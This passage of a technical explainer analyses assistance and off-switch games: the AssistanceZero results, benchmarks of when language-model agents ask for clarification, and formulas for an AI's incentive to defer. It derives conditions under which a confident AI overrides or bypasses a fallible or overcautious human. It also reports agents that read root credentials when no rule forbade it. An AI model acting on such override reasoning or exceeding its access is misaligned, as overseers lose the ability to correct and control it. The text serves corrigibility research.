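- a prediction of the goal, in the form of a probability for each block type at each location;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The third output serves as the belief. It replaces a distribution over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses with 1,100 small distributions, one for each location. This takes much less space, but it can't directly represent a belief like "the walls are either all stone or all wood".

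In each simulated step, the search picks an action for the assistant and samples the human's action from the network's prediction. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals, then feeds the extended history back into the network, which predicts the goal again. Unlike in QMDP, the simulated assistant learns more only if the simulated human does something informative, so in principle the search can account for the value of information.

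Solving for the policy also requires a model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people. The people had finished 25% of a house after three minutes and 95% after twenty. Models that choose actions only for their reward, including one that approximates the noisily rational human, predicted people's moves badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% in three minutes. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with some planning, and finished 26% after three minutes and 91% after twenty.

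Two further baselines copy how companies build language-model assistants. One predicts the human's next move and makes it when confident, like code autocomplete. The other starts from that model and learns to imitate an expert human helper (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The two halves of the table start from different models of the human. The comparison with PPO used an imitation model, and the later comparison used the one that also plans.

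| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human model: imitation* | | | |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| *Human model: imitation with planning* | | | |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

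Turning off the search after training didn't change the result, so AssistanceZero's lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. But a version without memory contributed nothing, as one would expect of an agent that can't accumulate evidence about θ.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

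The evidence on deference here consists of examples and participants' comments. Participants were impressed by how the assistant took correction. In one example, it builds the walls too high, the human breaks a single block, and it removes the rest of the extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't measure how often the assistant gave way to a correction, or whether it did so less as it grew more confident in its prediction of the house. They couldn't measure asking, because the players have no way to talk and the human has no off switch or veto. Mistakes are also easy to fix in this game, since either player can break a wrong block, so the assistant has little reason to hold back when in doubt.

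Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chatbots, in which θ is a written description of the user's task, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether the task was completed. They expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions, because it would have to work out the task over several turns.

### Learning to assist over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives guarantees for its simpler game of changing preferences, in which each round consists of one move by the human and one reply by the assistant. Unlike the robot in the original game, the assistant sees the reward after every round, but not the preference behind it.

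The human and the assistant need a shared code in which each of her actions prompts the reply she wants. Even in this small game, with ten preferences and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper avoids searching through them all by first fixing the assistant's reply to each of her actions. She then picks the action that works best for her current preference. Adding a useful reply helps less the more useful replies there already are, and good approximate methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

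The resulting algorithms run in a reasonable time. Over T rounds, they earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two sides agree beforehand on how her sequences of actions will encode instructions, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without this agreement and 0.01 with it.

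The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 63% with a comparably small shortfall unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. This is a limit on computation, so it would remain even if both sides wanted the same thing and knew it.

However, these results provide little evidence about whether deference lasts, because the preferences keep changing. The paper leaves open what happens in a long interaction under one fixed preference, where an assistant could run out of things to learn.

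### Do language-model agents work like this?

Developers don't build today's language-model agents by writing down a set Θ and solving for a policy. An agent may still behave as if it had a belief and knew the value of asking, and its stated confidence would be the obvious stand-in for that belief. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number.

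The most thorough evidence on when agents ask comes from *AM-Bench*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026). They wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks, one with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%.

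| Gap in the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Task finished | Constraints kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents asked most often when they couldn't tell what to produce. When nobody had told them what was off limits, they asked in only one run in twenty, finished the job as often as usual and almost always broke a rule. In one task, they read a file of root credentials in all three runs where the restriction wasn't stated and in none where it was.

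An unstated rule is hard to ask about. An agent has a reason to check only if it gives some probability to "she wouldn't want me to open this", and these figures can't show whether the agent considered that possibility.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by substituting results from the runs with complete instructions. The share of runs that both finished the task and followed the rules rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

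A belief-state policy should also ask more when more is at stake. If every amount in the mail example were ten times larger, a hint would be worth ten times as much, but the interruption would be no worse. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents managing computer systems asked more when it was unclear which target the user meant, but not consistently more when a mistake could do wider damage. How often they asked also depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku asked in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the harness, and DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. In Huang and colleagues' results, the harness mattered more than the model, mainly because agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and about 10% with the others.

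Some agents notice that a question is missing details and carry on anyway. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave the questions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead, and in three of the four conditions their answers then lost more quality than those of agents that had noticed nothing. This may be because people's intentions were harder to guess when the missing details were obvious. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can likewise recognise ambiguity without asking about it, and that they ask even less when they have retrieved documents. Outwardly, this behaviour resembles that of the QMDP assistant, which is uncertain but assigns no value to asking questions.

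Training can change how often agents ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to weigh the value of clarification, which asked for it on about 85.6% of vague instructions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of ordinary use, in which Claude Code paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

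Instructions also help. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to clarify a client's requirements before writing software for 100 projects based on real freelance jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and 67% of its programs passed every test. The simulated client stopped answering once coding began, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent asks less as it gets to know the person it works for.

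## Computing the incentive to defer at a given belief

The off-switch game consists of a single decision, so its incentive to defer, Δ, has an exact formula at any belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game around one action that the AI might take, such as booking the hotel. Let U be the value of that action to the human, on a scale where switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over U, which follows from its belief about θ, and it can learn more only from her decision. The AI moves first, and she decides only if it proposes the action and waits.

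| AI's move | Result if she would stop the action | Result if she would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. Proposing the action earns U with that probability and 0 otherwise, so under the AI's belief it is worth 𝔼[π(U)·U] on average. Acting at once is worth 𝔼[U] and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to defer is therefore

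Δ = 𝔼[π(U)·U] − max{𝔼[U], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as taking the smaller of two differences, so the formula also has this form:

Δ = min{ −𝔼[(1 − π(U))·U], 𝔼[π(U)·U] }

The expression on the left is the advantage of proposing over acting at once, and the one on the right is its advantage over switching off. They are easier to read in terms of her answer:

Δ = min{ −Pr(no) · 𝔼[U | no], Pr(yes) · 𝔼[U | yes] }

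Δ is positive only if the AI would judge the action bad after a "no" and good after a "yes". So the AI prefers to give her the final say only when it would have followed her answer anyway. Rob's Δ was negative on the bad line because he would still want to book after a "no".

Her answer is useful only because π depends on U. If a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead, proposing it would be worth half of 𝔼[U]. That is worse than acting at once if 𝔼[U] is positive and worse than switching off if it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch pressed at random to a lightning strike, which stops the machine but gives no information about whether its plan was good.

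### A human who never errs

In this game, a rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* shows that Δ is then never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the AI gives some probability to U being above 0 and some to U being below 0.

The proof is short. With a rational human, proposing earns U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max{U, 0}. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as acting at once would have earned, and at least as much as switching off. The same must be true of the averages, so Δ ≥ 0. For the strict part, put the rational policy into the formula:

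Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) · 𝔼[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) · 𝔼[U | U > 0] }

The quantity on the left is the expected loss she prevents by stopping bad actions, and the one on the right is the expected gain from the good actions she lets through. If both signs are possible, both quantities are positive, so the smaller one is too.

In the two hotel examples, the expected loss Alice prevents is the smaller quantity, so it equals the Δ found earlier: 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The theorem puts no limit on how confident the AI can be, but it guarantees only that Δ is above zero, and Δ can be as small as the expected loss the AI still thinks she might prevent.

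Neth objects that the theorem relies on strong assumptions about the AI as well as the human. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent may also refuse free information if it isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Any real AI has reason to doubt that it will, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

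These objections are weaker when the human's veto takes effect automatically, as it does in the game, because the AI then has nothing to update and no second choice to make. If the human is rational, proposing is also at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so even an agent focused on worst cases has no reason to avoid it. Neth notes that an AI averse to information may not defer if it chooses again after hearing the answer. With a binding veto, the danger is that the human's answer doesn't reflect what she wants.

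### When the AI is certain

Suppose the AI is certain what U is. The averages in the formula disappear, leaving

- Δ = −(1 − π(U)) · U if U is 0 or more
- Δ = π(U) · U if U is negative

(*The Off-Switch Game* prints these two cases the wrong way round.) Neither expression can be positive. Apart from the trivial case U = 0, Δ is zero if she is sure to allow a good action or sure to stop a bad one, and negative if there is any chance she makes a mistake. This is Corollary 1: if the AI is certain of her preferences, deferring is optimal only if she is rational.

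Certainty therefore has different results with different humans. If asking is free and the human never errs, the AI ends up indifferent. It expects her to make the choice it would have made, so it neither gains nor loses by letting her make it. If the human is fallible, the AI ends up overriding her. For example, an AI that is certain an action is worth 10, and knows that she wrongly stops one good action in a hundred, expects to lose 0.1 by asking. (If it is certain the action is bad, it switches itself off.)

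Even with a perfect human, the tie also breaks if asking her lowers the payoff. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that an AI with no uncertainty then never defers. In their version of the game, the AI first learns the human's preferences from a set of choices she has made.

An AI can be certain and still be wrong. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 humans with randomly generated tastes, each of whom made 30 noisy choices between pairs of options. They compared four ways for an AI to learn from the same choices. An AI that kept only the most probable account of the human's tastes discarded its uncertainty and never deferred. The other three kept a probability distribution, or an approximation to one, and made similar decisions to one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build such systems on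 models that give no measure of uncertainty.

### A bell-shaped belief

To see what happens on the way to certainty, suppose the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 of *The Off-Switch Game* gives Δ in this case:

Δ = σ² · 𝔼[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises. She corrects the AI when she reverses what it would have done by itself. If μ is positive, the AI would have acted, so a correction is a "no". If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so a correction is a "yes".

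The derivation uses a property of the normal distribution known as Stein's lemma. For any reasonably smooth function f,

𝔼[U · f(U)] = μ · 𝔼[f(U)] + σ² · 𝔼[f′(U)]

This follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of a normal density at u is the density times −(u − μ)/σ². Setting f = π shows that proposing is worth μ · 𝔼[π(U)] + σ² · 𝔼[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, the better alternative is worth μ, and subtracting it from the first term leaves −μ · (1 − 𝔼[π(U)]), which is −μ times the probability that she says no. If μ is negative, the better alternative is worth 0, so the first term stays as μ times the probability that she says yes. Both equal −|μ| · Pr(correction).

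The product |μ| · Pr(correction) is what the AI would expect to lose if corrections were equally frequent but independent of U. The term σ² · 𝔼[π′(U)], which is the covariance between U and the human's probability of allowing the action, is what the AI gains because her decisions do depend on U. This gain is large when the AI is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to the action's value. If she were, on average, more likely to stop better actions, 𝔼[π′(U)] would be negative and so would Δ.

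A rational human's π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so its average slope is the height of the AI's belief curve at that point. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the probability of falling below a given value, the formula becomes

Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ)

For a fallible human, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she perceives the value of each option with some random error, also normally distributed. If τ is the standard deviation of her error about the difference between acting and switching off, their result reduces to

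Δ = (σ²/T) · φ(μ/T) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/T), where T² = σ² + τ²

The table uses μ = 1 and compares a perfect human with one whose τ is 0.5. The imperfect human would wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 2% of the time and an action worth 0.1 about 42% of the time.

| σ | Gain from informed corrections (perfect human) | Loss if corrections were random (perfect human) | Δ, perfect human | Δ, fallible human |
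|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.0270 | 0.0228 | 0.0042 | −0.027 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000335 | 0.0000317 | 0.0000018 | −0.028 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.023 |

With a perfect human, Δ stays positive but falls very fast as σ shrinks. Halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 divides Δ by more than 2,000, because the action is now bad only if U is at least four standard deviations below its mean. At Δ = 0.0000018, the AI still strictly prefers to defer, but almost any inconvenience from deferring would outweigh the incentive.

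With the fallible human, Δ reaches zero when σ is about 0.74. At that point, the AI still assigns a 9% probability to the action being harmful. If its uncertainty shrinks any further, it acts without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational human instead. She chooses between options worth U and 0, so her policy is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

where a larger β means a more reliable human, as before. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity.) The average slope then works out as β · 𝔼[π(U) · (1 − π(U))]. It is small if her choices barely depend on U, and also if the AI can already predict what she will say. The pattern matches the table. The AI defers if it is uncertain and she is reliable, and acts alone in the opposite situation if μ is positive. At μ = 0, it does best to defer however noisy she is, because it has no preferred action for her mistakes to interrupt.

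The same paper finds that an AI is less useful if its uncertainty σ is made larger than its evidence warrants, although the formula might suggest doing this.

### Errors and costs in the mail example

Suppose the mail assistant can propose archiving and will do as the user says. As before, b is the probability that she wants archiving, which is worth +10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Her answer is wrong with probability ε in either case, and interrupting her reduces the payoff by c.

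If she wants the archiving, she says yes with probability 1 − ε, which contributes 10b(1 − ε). If she doesn't, she says yes by mistake with probability ε, which costs 10(1 − b)ε. The difference is 10(b − ε), from which the assistant must subtract c. Its best alternative is to archive at once, worth 20b − 10, if b is above one half, and to switch itself off otherwise. Both cases fit one formula:

Δ = 10 · (min(b, 1 − b) − ε) − c

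The probability that the assistant would choose wrongly by itself is min(b, 1 − b). Leaving costs aside, it should defer if it is more likely to be wrong than the human is.

| Belief b | ε = 0, c = 0 | ε = 0.1, c = 0 | ε = 0, c = 0.5 | ε = 0.1, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
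| **Defers when b is between** | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.15 and 0.85 |

In this formula, a 10% error rate narrows the range exactly as much as an interruption cost of 1, but the two lead to different behaviour once the assistant has stopped asking. Suppose the user is perfectly reliable, the interruption cost is 0.5, and the assistant has b = 0.97. The assistant archives without asking because the question would prevent an expected loss of only 0.3. But if the user said "no" without being asked, it would stop at once, since she is never wrong.

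Suppose asking has no cost, the error rate is 10% and b = 0.95. A "no" would lower the assistant's belief only to about 0.68, at which archiving is still worth 3.6, so if it were free to choose, it would archive over her objection. The upper limit of 0.9 is the belief at which a "no" would bring the assistant to even odds. Above that limit, no single answer from her would change its decision. With both an error rate and a cost, an assistant whose belief lies between 0.85 and 0.9 doesn't ask but would obey an unprompted "no", while one whose belief is above 0.9 would neither ask nor obey.

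Higher stakes also reduce the effect of an interruption penalty, but not the effect of her errors. If archiving were worth +100 or −100, an interruption penalty of 0.5 would stop the assistant from asking only within half a percentage point of certainty. With an error rate of 10%, it would still stop asking at probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, because the harm from her mistakes would also be ten times as large.

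*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives a similar threshold for a warehouse robot. The robot has detected that its next move would topple a stack of goods, but it doesn't know whether the operator would want it to stop. If she would, the move is worth −840 to her. Asking carries a penalty of 100. If she understands the question as a warning, the robot should ask whenever the probability that she would want it to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%. Any penalty for her stepping in raises the threshold.

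### When good and bad actions attract different errors

The mail formula gives the user one error rate, but people may be better at recognising bad proposals than good ones, or the reverse. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, and they drop the assumption of a normal distribution. They treat a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. Because there are only two options, a human who chooses wrongly always picks the one such a player would pick. The AI therefore faces one of four situations, depending on whether the action is good or bad and whether the human chooses rightly or wrongly. The players have the same aims in two of these situations and opposite aims in the rest.

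The AI's best move then depends on five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- G, its average value if it is good
- L, the average size of the loss if it is bad
- r₊, the probability that she allows a good action
- r₋, the probability that she stops a bad one

Proposing the action is worth p · r₊ · G − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · L. (Their theorem as printed has r₋ where 1 − r₋ should be, but the proof uses the right quantity.) It beats acting at once if

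(1 − p) · r₋ · L > p · (1 − r₊) · G

The left side is the expected loss the human prevents by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the expected gain she forgoes by stopping good ones. An AI that would otherwise act decides whether to defer by comparing only these two amounts.

This gives the AI more reason to bypass an overcautious human than a careless one. Suppose the mail assistant is 80% sure that the user wants the archiving. If she stops every bad proposal but also wrongly stops 30% of good ones, she prevents an expected loss of 2 but forgoes an expected gain of 2.4, so the assistant archives without asking. If she approves every good proposal but stops only 30% of bad ones, she prevents an expected loss of 0.6 and forgoes nothing, so the assistant defers even though she is a poor safeguard.

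Unequal stakes matter as much as unequal error rates. In the second hotel example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the room. A mail assistant with the same confidence would tolerate a user who was wrong up to 10% of the time, but Neth calculates that Rob books without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. Alice loses 5 on average from a wrong booking and 45 from a wrong refusal. In the first hotel example, where those losses are 20 and 30 and Rob is only 60% sure, he would tolerate an error rate of up to 31%.

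Benavoli and colleagues criticise the analysis for counterintuitively treating a fallible human as someone who minimises her own utility. The description is odd, but it doesn't affect the calculations, since the payoffs are the same whether she errs by accident or on purpose.

A more serious limitation is that Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of irrationality, but five numbers are enough only if the human's errors are unrelated to how much is at stake. Suppose good actions are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she wrongly stops a fifth of the small ones and none of the large ones. She allows 90% of good actions, and their average value is 10, so the formula gives a loss from her mistakes of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per good action. The actual loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The formula therefore makes deferring look worse than it is when the human errs less often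 at higher stakes, as a noisily rational human does.

When an AI is certain of an action's value, its incentive to override the human also depends on whether her errors become rarer as the stakes rise. With a noisily rational human whose β is 1, an AI that is certain an action is worth 1 expects to lose about 0.27 by asking. If it is certain the action is worth 10, it expects to lose less than 0.0005, because she would hardly ever stop such a valuable action. Benavoli and colleagues also analyse a human who can't tell two options apart if they differ by less than a fixed amount, but otherwise chooses perfectly. An AI that is certain of the options' values has a reason to bypass her only when the difference is too small for her to notice. When the difference is larger, it is indifferent between asking and bypassing her, as it would be with a perfect human.

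The toddler in the self-driving car is a different case, since a child's judgement doesn't improve when the journey is important. Neth gives reasons to expect persistent errors from adults too. Alice might lie about what she wants for strategic reasons, or deceive herself about it, and both can happen with important choices.

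## Following deference as evidence accumulates

The formula for Δ gives the AI's incentive to defer at a single belief. An AI's belief changes as it keeps observing a human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for future work the question of how the incentive changes with it. Their formula still shows which way the incentive tends to move.

### Why more evidence means less deference on average

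The argument in this part is a new derivation from the formula for Δ, not a theorem quoted from the literature. Suppose the AI is considering one action while hints about θ come in. Suppose also that the human's policy is fixed, so that for any given θ her chance of allowing the action stays the same. With U(θ) for the value of the action and π(θ) for the chance that she allows it, the formula becomes

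Δ(b) = Σ b(θ) · π(θ) · U(θ) − max{ Σ b(θ) · U(θ), 0 }

The first term, the value of proposing the action, is an average weighted by the belief, so it is linear in b. The second term, the value of the AI's best choice without her, is the larger of two linear functions, so it is convex. A linear function minus a convex one is concave, so the graph of the difference can bend downwards but never upwards.

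The AI's belief has no drift, so the average of its possible beliefs after the next hint equals its belief now. Averaged over those possible beliefs, the value of proposing is therefore the same as before, while the value of choosing alone is the same or higher. If b′ is the belief after the hint, then

𝔼[Δ(b′)] ≤ Δ(b)

So the AI can never expect a hint to strengthen its incentive to defer. The expected drop also has a simple meaning:

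Δ(b) − 𝔼[Δ(b′)] = 𝔼[ max{𝔼_b′[U], 0} ] − max{𝔼_b[U], 0}

The right-hand side is the value of the hint to an AI that has to decide alone. The AI's expected incentive to ask the human falls by that amount. If no possible hint would change what the AI would do alone, the expected incentive stays the same.

This holds even if the human is not rational or asking her carries a fixed penalty. Her mistakes affect only the linear term, and the penalty subtracts the same amount at every belief.

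When the human never errs, Δ is the difference between the reward the AI would get if it knew θ and the reward it can get by acting on its present belief. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, calls this difference the cost of uncertainty and shows that it is concave in the belief and falls in expectation with each signal. It is zero when the agent is certain. In this case, Δ measures only the uncertainty that matters for the AI's decision.

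Assuming a fixed human policy matters because an AI's incentive to defer can also change when the human's responses change. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot knows that its next grasp is hazardous, but the operator at first trusts it so much that she would let it go ahead even if it asked. Asking would therefore gain nothing and incur a penalty of 100. If the robot goes ahead, there is a 90% chance of a toppled stack or a dropped item, which a safe grasp never causes. After seeing such an accident, an operator who cares about them would stop the next grasp if asked. The robot gives a 50% chance to her being that kind of operator, so asking is now worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more than acting. The robot has learned nothing about what she wants, but its incentive to ask has risen because she would now respond differently. The paper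 leaves the best policy over many rounds as an open problem.

### The mail assistant, hint by hint

In the mail example, suppose the user answers questions wrongly 10% of the time and doesn't mind being interrupted. The incentive to defer is then 10 · (min(b, 1 − b) − 0.1). The table shows how this incentive changes as hints in favour of archiving come in, and compares it with the incentive when the user never errs.

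| Hints for, minus hints against | Belief b | Chance that archiving is wrong | Δ, user never errs | Δ, user errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 5.9% | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 1.5% | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.4% | 0.04 | −0.96 |

With the fallible user, the assistant stops asking after two agreeing hints, because the chance that she doesn't want the mail archived is then 1 in 17, while the chance that she would answer wrongly is 1 in 10. With the perfect user, the assistant always has some incentive to ask, but each further agreeing hint shrinks it by a factor of about four.

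The first two hints agree 68% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the assistant is back at even odds. On average, the assistant stops asking after just under three hints.

The expected incentive falls at some steps and stays level at others. At even odds it is 4, and it drops to 1 whichever way the first hint points. This drop of 3 equals the value of a free hint to an assistant deciding alone at even odds. At a belief of 0.8, the next hint moves the incentive from 1 to −0.41 with probability 0.68 or to 4 with probability 0.32. These average to 1, so the expected incentive doesn't fall. As shown earlier, a single hint at that belief is worth nothing to an assistant deciding alone.

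Unexpected evidence can also restore deference. If the belief is 0.941 and a hint against archiving arrives, the belief returns to 0.8 and Δ rises from −0.41 to 1. The assistant then starts asking again. This helps only if the assistant hasn't archived the mail yet or will face the same choice again with new mail.

Such surprises are more common when the assistant's belief favors the wrong answer. For example, an assistant may put probability 0.8 on its user wanting archiving when she does not. She gives a hint against it 80% of the time, so someone who knows her wishes would expect the assistant's Δ to rise from 1 to about 3.1 after the next hint. If she does want archiving, that person would expect it to fall to about 0.5. More evidence therefore tends to bring deference back in the cases that need it as long as the assistant understands her hints correctly, but an assistant that misreads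 them lacks this protection.

### How fast the incentive shrinks

For a bell-shaped belief, suppose that each observation equals U plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. If the belief starts with standard deviation σ₀, then after n observations

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + n/s²

For large n, σ² is therefore close to s²/n. Once the mean μ is several standard deviations from zero, the earlier formula for a perfect human is close to

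Δ ≈ (σ³/μ²) · φ(μ/σ)

The normal density φ(μ/σ) contains the factor exp(−μ²/2σ²), and substituting s²/n for σ² gives exp(−n · μ²/2s²). So Δ shrinks roughly exponentially in the number of observations. It shrinks faster when the action is clearly good or clearly bad, and when the observations are precise.

For example, let σ₀ and s both be 2, and suppose the mean stays at 1. The standard deviation falls to 1 after three observations, to 0.5 after 15 and to 0.25 after 63. These are rows of the earlier table, in which Δ with a perfect human falls from 0.396 to 0.0000018. Any fixed cost of asking will exceed it sooner or later:

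| Cost of asking | Observations after which the AI stops asking |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 37 |

Making the penalty for asking ten times smaller keeps the AI asking for only 12 to 14 more observations. With the fallible human from the earlier table, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the AI stops asking after seven observations even if there is no penalty.

The exponential rate applies when μ has settled away from zero. Averaged over all the values U might have, Δ falls only about as fast as 1/n. If U is close to zero, the AI needs many observations to find out whether the action is good or bad, and until then it has a reason to ask, though little is at stake.

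If θ has only finitely many possible values, even the average Δ falls exponentially. In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) studied a decision-maker who buys signals before choosing among finitely many actions. They proved that the gap between the value of full information and the value of n signals falls like ρⁿ/√n, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more informative signals. With a perfect human, this gap is the expected Δ after n hints.

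For hints that are right 80% of the time, ρ is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. Their exact formula doesn't cover signals that, like these hints, shift the odds in equal steps, but the exponential rate is the same. The expected Δ in the mail example is 5 at the start, 2 after one hint, 1.04 after three, 0.20 after ten and 0.016 after twenty. The expected Δ falls more slowly than in the column of agreeing hints because mixed hints sometimes keep the assistant near even odds. With more than two possible values of θ, Moscarini and Smith found that the rate depends on the two that are hardest to tell apart.

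They also showed that someone who pays a fixed price per signal buys a finite number of signals, and that this number grows only logarithmically as the price falls. The number of hints needed to end the assistant's questions grows similarly as the interruption cost falls. With a perfect user and an interruption cost of 0.5, the assistant stops asking when hints one way outnumber hints the other way by three. If the cost is fifty times smaller, it stops when the difference is five.

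### Assistants that weigh the cost of a question

Some language-model assistants now explicitly weigh asking the user a question against acting at once. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one called REVOIR. It keeps several weighted guesses, written in ordinary language, about what the user means. Before asking a question, it simulates the user's answer under these guesses, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the question and the answer.

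In simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

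In a second test, on ambiguous questions, the researchers compared users who had to accept the assistant's first answer with users who could correct it. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it, because it could learn much of the same information by acting and being corrected. It was the only method that did so in the comparison using a small Llama model. An assistant can therefore ask fewer questions without becoming harder to correct.

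Models that reasoned without an explicit estimate of this kind asked for very few clarifications, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that they generally asked for fewer when given more reasoning effort. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) removed the cost term from a web agent that learns its user's preferences, and the agent then asked 1.79 times as many questions.

The REVOIR experiments used simulated users, and each test covered a single conversation or task, so there is no evidence of how often the assistant would ask the same person questions after a year. The assistant also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop gathering evidence too early, as the mail assistant can at a belief of 0.8.

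### Robots that hear an order and can refuse it

So far the AI has been choosing whether to ask. Milli and colleagues studied whether a robot obeys after it has heard the human. In their supervision POMDP, the robot uses her latest order and all the earlier ones to estimate θ before it acts. They measure its obedience, which is the probability that it does what she ordered. They also measure its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it expects to earn for her compared with following the order. (They write the advantage as Δ, but it is not the incentive to defer.)

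The three main theorems apply to the simplified version with independent rounds. The reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, with weights θ.

1. The best robot, which acts on its average estimate of θ, never has a negative autonomy advantage, because following the order is always one of its options. The advantage is zero in every round only if the robot always obeys.
2. Suppose a robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, and it follows an order whenever no other action is better. Its obedience then converges to the probability that her order is optimal, and its autonomy advantage converges to the full difference in reward between perfect orders and hers.
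3. The best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational.

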